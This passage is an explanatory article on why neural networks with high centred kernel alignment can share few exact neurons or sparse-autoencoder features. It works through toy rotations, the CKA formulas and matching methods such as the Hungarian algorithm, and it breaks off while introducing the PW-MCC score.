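# Why networks with high Centred Kernel Alignment can share few exact features

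## Activations, neurons and features

Centred Kernel Alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed it for comparing networks that differ in width or random starting weights, and it is now one of the most widely used measures of its kind. Feature matching is a finer comparison that counts how many of one network's individual parts, either neurons or learned features, have a counterpart in the other. Two networks can score near the maximum on CKA and still have few of these parts in common.

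Suppose two image classifiers have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. A researcher shows both the same few thousand photographs, records the outputs of one middle layer in each, and gets a CKA close to 1. For each neuron in the first network, she then looks for a neuron in the second whose output rises and falls on the same photographs. She finds a near-perfect match for a few neurons, but for most, the best candidate is only loosely related. Both measurements can be correct because they depend on different properties of the same recorded outputs.

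### The activation matrix

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually passes it through a simple non-linear function, and puts out one number, its activation. Four pictures shown to a layer of two neurons might give these eight numbers:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 2 | 2 |
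| White cat | 2 | 0 |
| Black car | 0 | 2 |
| White car | 0 | 0 |

An activation matrix records a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A survey of ways to compare networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), defines a layer's representation as this matrix. The same layer therefore has a different representation for a different set of inputs.

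Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. The four pictures are at the corners of a square. The black cat is 2 away from both the white cat and the black car, and about 2.83 from the white car. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of neurons. The direction (1, 0) is neuron 1 alone, and it separates cats from cars. The direction (1, 1) runs from the white car to the black cat.

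Each column shows one neuron's activations across the inputs. Neuron 1's activations average 1, and each is 1 above or below that average, so their variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is 1. In this square, the variance is the same in every direction. If neuron 1 gave 6 for each cat instead of 2, its variance would be 9. The square would become a rectangle three times as long as wide, and the distances between pictures would depend mostly on whether they showed cats or cars.

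Correlation measures whether two neurons rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract each neuron's average from its activations, multiply the two deviations for each input, average the products, and divide by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). The result ranges from −1 to 1. For neurons 1 and 2 the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the correlation is 0. Knowing that a picture shows a cat doesn't help predict its colour. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early test of whether networks from different random starts learn the same features, used correlation because it does not depend on scale. A neuron in another network that gave 20, 20, 0 and 0 would correlate perfectly with neuron 1.

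The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u| |v|). It depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.71. Correlation is the cosine similarity of two columns after subtracting each column's average. It can compare columns from two networks as long as both networks received the same inputs. Comparing directions by cosine similarity requires shared axes, which two separately trained networks lack because neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 1 in one network does not correspond to neuron 1 in the other.

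### The same square in a second network

Now suppose that a second network gives these activations for the same four pictures:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 4 | 2 |
| White cat | 2 | 0 |
| Black car | 2 | 4 |
| White car | 0 | 2 |

The plotted pictures again form a square, now about 1.41 times as large and standing on one corner, but each picture has the same neighbours as before. Size and tilt don't affect CKA, so these two representations get a score of exactly 1.

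The individual neurons of the two networks differ, however. Neuron 1 of the second network responds most to the black cat, half as much to the white cat and the black car, and not at all to the white car. It mixes the two neurons of the first network in equal parts. Every neuron of one network correlates with every neuron of the other at 0.71 or −0.71, so none has a clear counterpart. These correlations are fairly strong only because each neuron mixes just two others. An even mix of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variances would correlate with each of them at 0.1.

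Neuroscientists describe the same effect in terms of tuning curves. A tuning curve shows how one neuron's response varies over a range of stimuli. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that many different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry for the whole population.

### Neurons and features

Both toy networks encode the same two facts about each picture. In the first network, each fact has its own neuron. In the second, no single neuron separates the cats from the cars, but subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 does, giving 2 for both cats and −2 for both cars.

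A neuron is a component of the network, while a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The two toy networks have the same features but different neurons.

Researchers define "feature" in different ways, though. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but did not insist on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers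 use the word for neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour), and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Kornblith and colleagues, in their work on CKA, write of similarity between "features" to mean similarity between single neurons, the columns of the activation matrix.

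Some layers encourage features to line up with neurons. If a layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, the neuron axes differ from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. In a transformer language model, every layer adds its output to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. No non-linear function is applied separately to each axis of this sum, so there is little reason to expect any single axis to be meaningful.

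### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even a privileged basis cannot give every feature its own neuron if there are more features than neurons. A network can still encode them all by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature makes others seem slightly active as well, which is called interference. For instance, five features in a layer of two neurons can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A feature at full strength then produces a false reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. A non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the negative readings, and the positive ones do little harm as long as features are sparse,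 meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that in large language models it is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

If features are directions that no neuron marks, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for this purpose. It takes in the activations h of one layer for one input. Its encoder turns them into a list z that is usually several times longer than h but almost entirely zeros. Each entry of the list is a latent. Its decoder stores one direction per latent and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of those directions, with the entries of z as weights. In the standard version, training minimises

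‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy. One would rather penalise the number of non-zero latents, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The penalty on the sum leaves a loophole, because an SAE could halve every latent, double the length of every decoder direction, and pay less without being any sparser. Designers usually close it by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

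This objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, whether or not they match the features the network really uses, so a latent is only an estimate of a feature. Researchers can compare latents in two ways. They can treat a latent's values over many inputs as a new column and correlate it with other columns, or they can compare the latents' decoder directions, which are vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs by the cosine similarity of these vectors, which equals their dot product when they have unit length. That works directly for two SAEs of the same layer because they share the layer's axes.

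### Three ways for networks to be alike

Two networks can be alike in how they arrange their inputs, in which individual features they contain, or in how they compute, and similarity in one of these respects does not guarantee similarity in the others.

Two networks arrange inputs similarly if pictures that are close together in one are also close together in the other. CKA measures this kind of similarity, and the two squares are perfectly similar in this sense.

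Checking whether two networks contain the same individual features requires matching their units, and the result depends on whether those units are neurons or features. The toy networks share both features but neither neuron. Two networks can also share features but arrange inputs differently. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes one system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. The two would be identical as measured by linear regression from one to the other, since each signal is present in both. They would be very dissimilar as measured by distances between inputs, because signal A dominates the distances in one and signal B in the other. Stretching the toy square into a rectangle has the same effect on a smaller scale.

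Computation is harder to pin down, because two systems can produce identical outputs in different ways. Quicksort and bubblesort, another example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, return the same sorted list by very different steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One program sorts the list and compares it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order, while another counts to find duplicates. Neural networks allow even more variation, because many settings of the weights and many patterns of activity can support the same function, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes.

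The toy networks show why it can be unclear whether two networks perform the same computation. Suppose the next layer has to pick out black cats. In the first network, a neuron in that layer can add the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and respond when the sum exceeds 3. In the second, it can take only neuron 1 as input and apply the same threshold. The wiring differs, but one could fairly call this the same computation in two coordinate systems. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation, the algorithm that explains a model's behaviour, relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they find that defining it without one leads to pathological results.

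### What carries over from one model to another

Interpretability researchers try to work out what models have learned and why they behave as they do. The work is slow and new models appear constantly, so researchers would like to reuse findings from one model when they study the next. How much they can reuse depends on the way in which the models are similar.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. In the first toy network, "neuron 1 is above 1" is a perfect probe for cats. In the second network, the same rule labels the black car a cat. Refitting the probe fixes this, since neuron 1 minus neuron 2 separates cats from cars without error. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity, which is a shared shape, from alignment, which is a shared set of directions. A probe works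 across networks without refitting only if they are aligned, and no measure that ignores rotation can detect alignment. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues study two languages inside one model, where both use the same axes from the start.

Steering has the same weakness. Steering a model means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs, to change its output in a chosen way. Adding 2 to neuron 1 in the first toy network turns the white car's activations into those of the white cat. In the second network, the same addition moves the white car's activations halfway towards those of the black cat, changing kind and colour together. To transfer a direction between separately trained models, researchers therefore first fit a map from one activation space to the other. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025)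 transfer steering directions between language models in this way.

Explanations transfer less easily between networks. "Neuron 1 detects cats" is true of the first toy network and false of the second, and fitting a map between them doesn't change that. An explanation of a whole circuit is even harder to transfer, because the second model has to carry out the same steps. But a successful transfer would be very useful. Sun and Toneva point out that if a small model provably implements the same algorithm as a large one, researchers could analyse the small model and apply the explanation to the large one, which may be impractical to analyse directly.

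## How CKA is computed and why rotation leaves it unchanged

To compare two layers with CKA, a researcher shows both networks the same n inputs and records each layer's activations in a matrix, X for one layer and Y for the other. Both matrices have n rows, but they can have different numbers of columns because the layers can differ in width.

### From activations to a score

The first step is centring, which means subtracting each neuron's average from its column, as for a correlation. This moves the cloud of points to the origin without changing its shape. From here on, X and Y stand for the centred matrices, whose rows are:

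| Input | First network (X) | Second network (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| White cat | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Black car | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| White car | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The next step is to compute a Gram matrix for each network, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of rows. In the first network, the black cat's dot product is 2 with itself, −2 with the white car and 0 with the other two pictures. Every entry in the second network's matrix is double its counterpart in the first, so the same products are 4, −4 and 0. The rows and columns of a Gram matrix correspond to the n inputs, so it is n × n however wide the layer is. The two matrices can therefore be compared entry by entry without knowing which neuron corresponds to which.

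CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables, with each table read as one long list of n² numbers:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each toy table has eight non-zero entries, ±2 in one and ±4 in the other, with the same signs in the same places. The numerator is 8 × 2 × 4 = 64. The norms are √32 and √128, and their product is also 64, so CKA is 1. Dividing by the norms cancels any overall difference in scale.

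Centring matters because many layers output only non-negative numbers. Without it, all the dot products would be non-negative too, and the two tables could look alike merely because they share a large constant part. Leaving it out can also lower a score that should be high. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) gives the example of two classes of points that a straight line separates perfectly, where one would expect the points and their labels to have an alignment of 1. If a share α of the points belongs to one class, the older uncentred measure gives √(α² + (1 − α)²), which is only 0.71 for classes of equal size, while the centred measure gives 1 for any mix of the two classes.

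The dot product is one example of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Other kernels give non-linear versions of CKA. For any kernel, the numerator of CKA divided by (n − 1)² is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which statisticians use to test whether two sets of variables are independent. CKA normalises HSIC to remove the effect of scale. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that falls off with distance, exp(−d²/2σ²), where a small σ emphasises close neighbours. It gave results similar to the linear kernel in most of their experiments. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear kernel as the near-universal choice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the standard estimate of HSIC can inflate the score when there are few inputs,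 though an unbiased estimate is available.

### The same score from pairs of neurons

Although the formula compares inputs, one can also read it as a comparison of neurons, thanks to an identity that Kornblith and colleagues put at the centre of their method:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖²

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for every pair of neurons, one from each network, and the entry is the dot product of their two columns. The similarity of inputs i and j is a sum over neurons a of X(i,a)·X(j,a) in the first network, and a sum over neurons b of Y(i,b)·Y(j,b) in the second. When we multiply these two sums and add up the results over all i and j, each pair of neurons a and b contributes the sum over i of X(i,a)·Y(i,b), times the sum over j of X(j,a)·Y(j,b). Both factors equal the dot product of columns a and b, so each pair contributes the square of its entry in YᵀX, which makes the two sides equal.

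The same identity turns ‖XXᵀ‖ into ‖XᵀX‖, which gives the usual formula for linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This form often takes much less computation. With 10,000 inputs and 500 neurons per layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has 250,000. The numerator in this form is a sum of squares, so the score cannot be negative.

If every neuron has a variance of 1, each dot product is n times a correlation, and the n's cancel. The numerator becomes the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of neurons. One pair with a correlation of 1 then adds as much as four pairs with a correlation of 0.5, or 64 pairs with a correlation of 0.125. The sum can therefore be the same whether each neuron has one perfect partner or many weak ones, although matching depends on that difference.

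When variances differ, CKA is computed from covariances instead of correlations, so neurons with a large variance count for more. Stretching the first toy square into the rectangle with variances of 9 and 1 leaves each neuron perfectly correlated with its original, but CKA between the square and the rectangle is only 10/√164, or about 0.78.

### Four neurons and a rotation

Network A has four neurons. Each carries one feature of its own, with a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. Network B has the same activations after a rotation, so that each of its neurons is a mix of all four of A's:

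| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The weights form an orthogonal matrix because each row has length 1 and any two rows are perpendicular. B's neurons therefore also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Because A's neurons are uncorrelated, each weight in the table is also the correlation between the two neurons it links.

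All 16 correlations are 0.5 or −0.5, so their squares sum to 16 × 0.25 = 4. Within each network, every neuron correlates perfectly with itself and not at all with the others, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are each √4 in the same units. CKA is therefore 4/(√4 × √4) = 1. But if a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7 in absolute value, none of the four neurons has a match.

Now suppose that B has the same four neurons as A in a different order. Four of the 16 correlations are 1 and the other 12 are 0. The squares again add up to 4 and CKA is again 1, but this time every neuron has an exact match.

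| Network B | Correlations with A | Sum of squares | CKA | Neurons matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, 4 neurons | 4 at 1, 12 at 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Rotated, 4 neurons | 16 at ±0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Rotated, 64 neurons | 4,096 at ±0.125 | 64 | 1 | 0 of 64 |

With more neurons, the correlations get smaller. An even mix of p neurons correlates with each of them at 1/√p, which is 0.125 for 64 neurons. A random rotation gives correlations of various sizes, but their root mean square is still 1/√p. With 64 neurons, the 0.7 threshold for a match is more than five times that value, so practically no neuron would have a match, though CKA would still be 1.

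Any rotation multiplies the activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The Gram matrix of the rotated activations is (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the same as before. Reordering neurons is a special case, because a matrix that shuffles neurons is also orthogonal. Four neurons can be reordered in only 24 ways but rotated in infinitely many. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines one distance that allows only reorderings and another that allows any rotation, and calls the first the most stringent notion of similarity.

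*Soft Matching Distance* shows the effect of a random rotation on the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the layer's 64 filters respond to edges at particular angles. After the filter weights are rotated, the individual filters show almost no trace of these edge detectors. Because the filters act directly on the image, rotating their weights has the same effect as rotating the layer's activations before the non-linear function. CKA between the original and rotated activations is therefore 1.

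### What a score of exactly 1 implies

Rotation and rescaling leave CKA at 1, and for linear CKA nothing else does. The cosine similarity of two tables of dot products is 1 only if one table is a positive multiple of the other, so a score of 1 means that YYᵀ = s²XXᵀ for some number s. The squared distance between inputs i and j is entry (i,i) plus entry (j,j) minus twice entry (i,j), so all distances in Y are s times those in X. Clouds of points with distances in the same proportions have the same shape, just as triangles do, so Y must be a rotated copy of X, scaled by s. If one layer is wider than the other, we can match their widths by giving the narrower one extra neurons that always output 0.

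Every direction in A therefore also exists in B. In the four-neuron example, A's first feature is half the sum of B's four neurons. B has no neuron for this feature, but a linear readout recovers it exactly. So rotation can explain why neurons don't match, but not why a feature is missing. If A encodes something as a direction and B doesn't encode it at all, CKA between them is below 1.

This holds only for the inputs compared. Centring sets a feature to zero if it never varies on those inputs, so two networks can score 1 on photographs of animals and still respond differently to road signs. The result also depends on using the linear kernel. Yamins and Nayebi point out that a score of 1 with a non-linear kernel need not imply any linear map between the activations.

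### Scores close to 1 and scores close to 0

In practice, networks rarely score exactly 1. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, study mathematically when networks that solve the same task have to resemble each other, and they prove a version of the converse for scores near 1. Let c be the CKA score, and let Y belong to the wider layer if the widths differ. Some rotated and rescaled copy of X then lies within a root-mean-square distance of

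(2r)^(1/4) · ‖K‖^(1/2) · (1 − c)^(1/4)

from Y, where K is Y's Gram matrix divided by the number of inputs, and r is at most the number of neurons in both layers together. The bound is zero at c = 1, but the fourth root means that it shrinks slowly. For two layers of the same width with equal variance in every direction, the squared error can be up to 2√(1 − c) of Y's total variance. That is 45% at a CKA of 0.95, 20% at 0.99 and 2% at 0.9999. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the bound is weaker still. These are worst cases, and Yamins and Nayebi show that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 − c if the number of active directions stays fixed and none of their variances gets close to zero.

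Two networks can therefore have a high CKA score without sharing every feature. Suppose each network encodes 20 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and they share 19 of them. The sum of squared correlations is 19 and the denominator is 20, so CKA is 0.95. In this simple case, CKA equals the fraction of features the networks share, and rotating the neurons doesn't change it. Networks can have a high score but few features in common only if the features overlap or differ in variance, or if the method of finding them is unreliable.

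Low scores are harder to interpret. Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function while their CKA tends to zero. Both networks have the same two uncorrelated features. The first has M copies of neuron 1 and one copy of neuron 2, and the second has one copy of neuron 1 and M copies of neuron 2. In each network, the copies share the original neuron's outgoing weight equally, so the next layer receives the same input as before. But the copies stretch the cloud of points in different directions, and CKA becomes

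2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 0.8 for two copies, about 0.2 for ten and about 0.02 for a hundred. A linear map takes either layer's activations to the other's without error, so the two layers would count as identical under linear regression. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA by itself proves little.

### Why ignore rotation but not stretching

Kornblith and colleagues had to choose which differences between networks a measure should ignore. Some earlier measures were unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including rotation and stretching. The usual argument for ignoring these transformations is that the next layer can undo them. If one multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by the inverse of M, that layer's output stays the same.

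"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" gives a theorem as its main practical objection to similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activations of different inputs are linearly independent, an invertible linear transformation can turn its activations into those of any other such layer. These measures must therefore give every such layer the same score. This is a problem in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training images.

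They also argue that stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most. Networks trained from different random starts also have the most variance in the same directions, so the scale of a direction carries information that a measure should keep. A measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of individual neurons ignores every invertible linear transformation, because any such transformation is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation. The theorem therefore applies to that measure too.

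Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be unaffected by rotation. The measure has to be unaffected by the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, and invariance to rotation guarantees this. Rotation also preserves all distances between inputs. If the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent normal distributions of equal variance, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs.

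### The layer test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for comparing CKA with other similarity measures. If two networks have the same architecture but different random starts, each layer in one should be most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often this held under each measure. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time.

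| Measure | Correct layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with the distance-based kernel | 80.6% to 99.3%, depending on σ |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Linear regression fits each neuron of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. CCA looks for weighted sums in both networks that correlate as strongly as possible. Basic CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation. CKA differs from HSIC only in being normalised, so the low result for HSIC shows how much of CKA's success comes from normalisation.

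The gap was much smaller for Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation models, and every measure did far better than chance. Linear CKA found the right layer 74% to 96% of the time, and one version of CCA did so 88% to 95% of the time, depending on where in each layer they took the activations.

A later comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 similarity measures through six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish models trained on true labels from models trained on random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models, and no measure did well everywhere. One test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get further apart. On ResNet18, an image classifier, the rank correlation with the expected order was 0.87 for CKA and 0.01 for a measure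 based on one-to-one matching of neurons. On BERT, a language model, it was 0.96 for CKA and 0.99 for the matching measure.

The layer test is good evidence that networks trained from different random starts arrange inputs similarly at the same depth. But it isn't evidence that they share neurons, because randomly rotating each layer's activations would leave all the CKA scores unchanged.

### How freely real networks can rotate

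The examples above rotate a layer by hand, but training probably can't produce just any rotation. The usual argument is that the next layer's weights can undo a rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* objects that this overlooks the non-linear function between the rotation and those weights. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it changes its output in a way that later weights generally can't undo.

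*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the training argument for ignoring rotation doesn't carry over from gradient descent to Adam, a popular optimiser that gives each weight its own step size based on its past squared gradients. Squaring numbers one by one and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first, so Adam's path depends on the axes. Only reorderings and changes of sign leave it unaffected. Singh tested this on the attention heads of transformers, where one can rotate the query and key weights together without changing the model's function. Copies that differed only by such a rotation stayed alike under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights were 56% apart. The experiment rotated weights inside attention heads rather than a whole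 layer's activations, and it doesn't show that Adam leads different random starts to the same axes.

*Soft Matching Distance* provides more direct evidence. Khosla and Williams took pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts, gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random set of axes, and measured how well the individual neurons matched at each stage. The match was best with no rotation and got steadily worse as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers and even between networks with different architectures or training data. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference on average. They describe the axes as similar but not identical, so some of the mismatch between neurons remains to be explained.

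Yamins and Nayebi prove that if a linear map relates two networks exactly at each of two successive layers, before the non-linear function, then every used neuron in the first of those layers has a counterpart in the other network that is the same up to scale. A neuron is used if its input crosses zero on some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Each used ReLU neuron leaves a kink in the next layer's input, where the slope changes because the neuron switches on or off, and a linear map cannot remove or move that kink. If a task needs at least 48 used neurons in a layer of 64, then at least 75% of the neurons match.

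A CKA of 1 implies such a linear map, so the theorem limits what rotation can explain. If all four neurons in the example feed ReLUs that the next layer uses, the rotated network can score 1 at that layer but not at the following one as well. The theorem applies only to exact linear maps. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, but its error term contains a constant that depends on the set of networks, so it gives no general match rate for a CKA of, say, 0.95.

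They also prove that in networks without redundant neurons, a linear match at the last layer almost always forces neurons to match in the layers before it. They leave open whether trained networks come close enough to this ideal. In transformers, the results apply to the neurons and attention heads inside each layer, but not to the axes of the residual stream. The residual streams of two transformers can therefore be linearly related at every depth without sharing any axes.

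## How one-to-one feature matching is done

CKA gives a score of 1 when a network is compared with a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered or rotated. One-to-one matching distinguishes the two cases because it pairs individual units and then checks how well each pair matches. The procedure is the same for neurons and SAE latents.

### From a similarity table to a match rate

A researcher first computes the similarity between every unit of network A and every unit of network B. She then pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, with no unit in more than one pair. Finally, she sets a threshold and counts the pairs that reach it. That count divided by the number of units is the match rate. For two networks with three units each, the similarities might be:

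| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Greedy matching pairs the two units with the highest number in the table, sets them aside, and repeats, but it can miss the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B1 at 0.95 and A3 with B3 at 0.60, which leaves A2 with B2 at only 0.30, for a total of 1.85. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead makes A1's match slightly worse but A2's much better, and raises the total to 2.25, the highest of the six possible ways to pair the units.

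A real layer has too many possible pairings to check them all, since even ten units allow 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. It gives each row and column a number, called a label, so that no entry exceeds the sum of its row and column labels. In the example, the row labels can be 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and the column labels 0.10, 0 and 0. A full pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all the labels, which is 2.25 here. The algorithm adjusts the labels until some pairing's total equals their sum, which proves that the pairing is optimal.

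The match rate depends on the threshold and on the pairing rule:

| Pairing rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Highest total (Hungarian) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Most pairs above the threshold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Exclusive pairs only | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the Hungarian algorithm finds no match, because raising the total meant leaving out the excellent pair A1–B1. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) avoids this by applying the threshold first. It links all pairs of units that reach the threshold, then chooses as many links as possible without using any unit twice. It also reports a stricter, exclusive count, which includes a link only if neither of its units has another link. At 0.7, A1 has links to both B1 and B2, and A2 has one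 to B1, so no link qualifies. The two counts were similar on real SAEs. For SAEs trained on different collections of text, the first count matched 26% to 59% of latents and the exclusive count 25% to 57%.

Many SAE studies use a threshold of 0.7, which is fairly loose. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance. In the cats-and-cars toy example, every correlation between the two networks' neurons is 0.71 or −0.71, so one-to-one matching gives a match rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.7 and 0% at 0.75. The exclusive rule gives 0% at both thresholds.

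The threshold matters less if most pairs are either clearly good or clearly bad matches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the similarities formed one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones.

### Choosing a measure of similarity

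Correlation between activations works for any two models that receive the same inputs. Language models may split the same text into different tokens, which can make it necessary to align the tokens first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) had to do this to compare Llama and Qwen in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Peng and colleagues avoided the problem by studying embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

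Comparing decoder directions requires no inputs, but comparing them between two different models requires a fitted map from one activation space to the other. A low cosine similarity can then mean either that the feature is missing or that the map is poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map and checked the mapped directions by steering one model with a latent's original direction and the other with the mapped version. They then had a language model rate how similar the resulting texts were.

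Cosine and correlation can give different match rates even when both can be computed, because the decoder direction doesn't determine which inputs a latent fires on. Peng and colleagues counted how many latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of five larger SAEs. For Google's Gemini embedding model, 72.6% had a match in all five by decoder cosine, but only 59.7% did by correlation. The gap was smaller for Nvidia's Nemotron model, at 69.4% by cosine and 66.4% by correlation.

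A latent also has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to activations. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the runs disagreed, the similarities were usually low in both, so latents with a clear counterpart tended to get the same partner in each run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside the share of latents whose best decoder cosine exceeds 0.7. It also excludes latents whose own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, many of which collapsed during training. Excluding them raises the match rate, so two studies can report different rates for the same pair of SAEs.

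*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched SAE latents between layers of the language model Gemma 2. Matching by encoder directions alone worked poorly, while matching by decoder directions alone worked about as well as using both. Activations grow from layer to layer, and in these SAEs the growth appears in the threshold at which each latent fires, not in the length of its decoder direction. Multiplying each direction by its latent's threshold gave better matches, as judged by a language model that compared descriptions of the paired latents. Paulo and Belrose caution that these SAEs all started from the same random seed, which may have made their latents easier to match.

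### Averaging the similarities

Instead of counting matches, one can average the similarity of all the pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely check whether SAEs find the same features on every training run. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two SAEs with n latents each, it is

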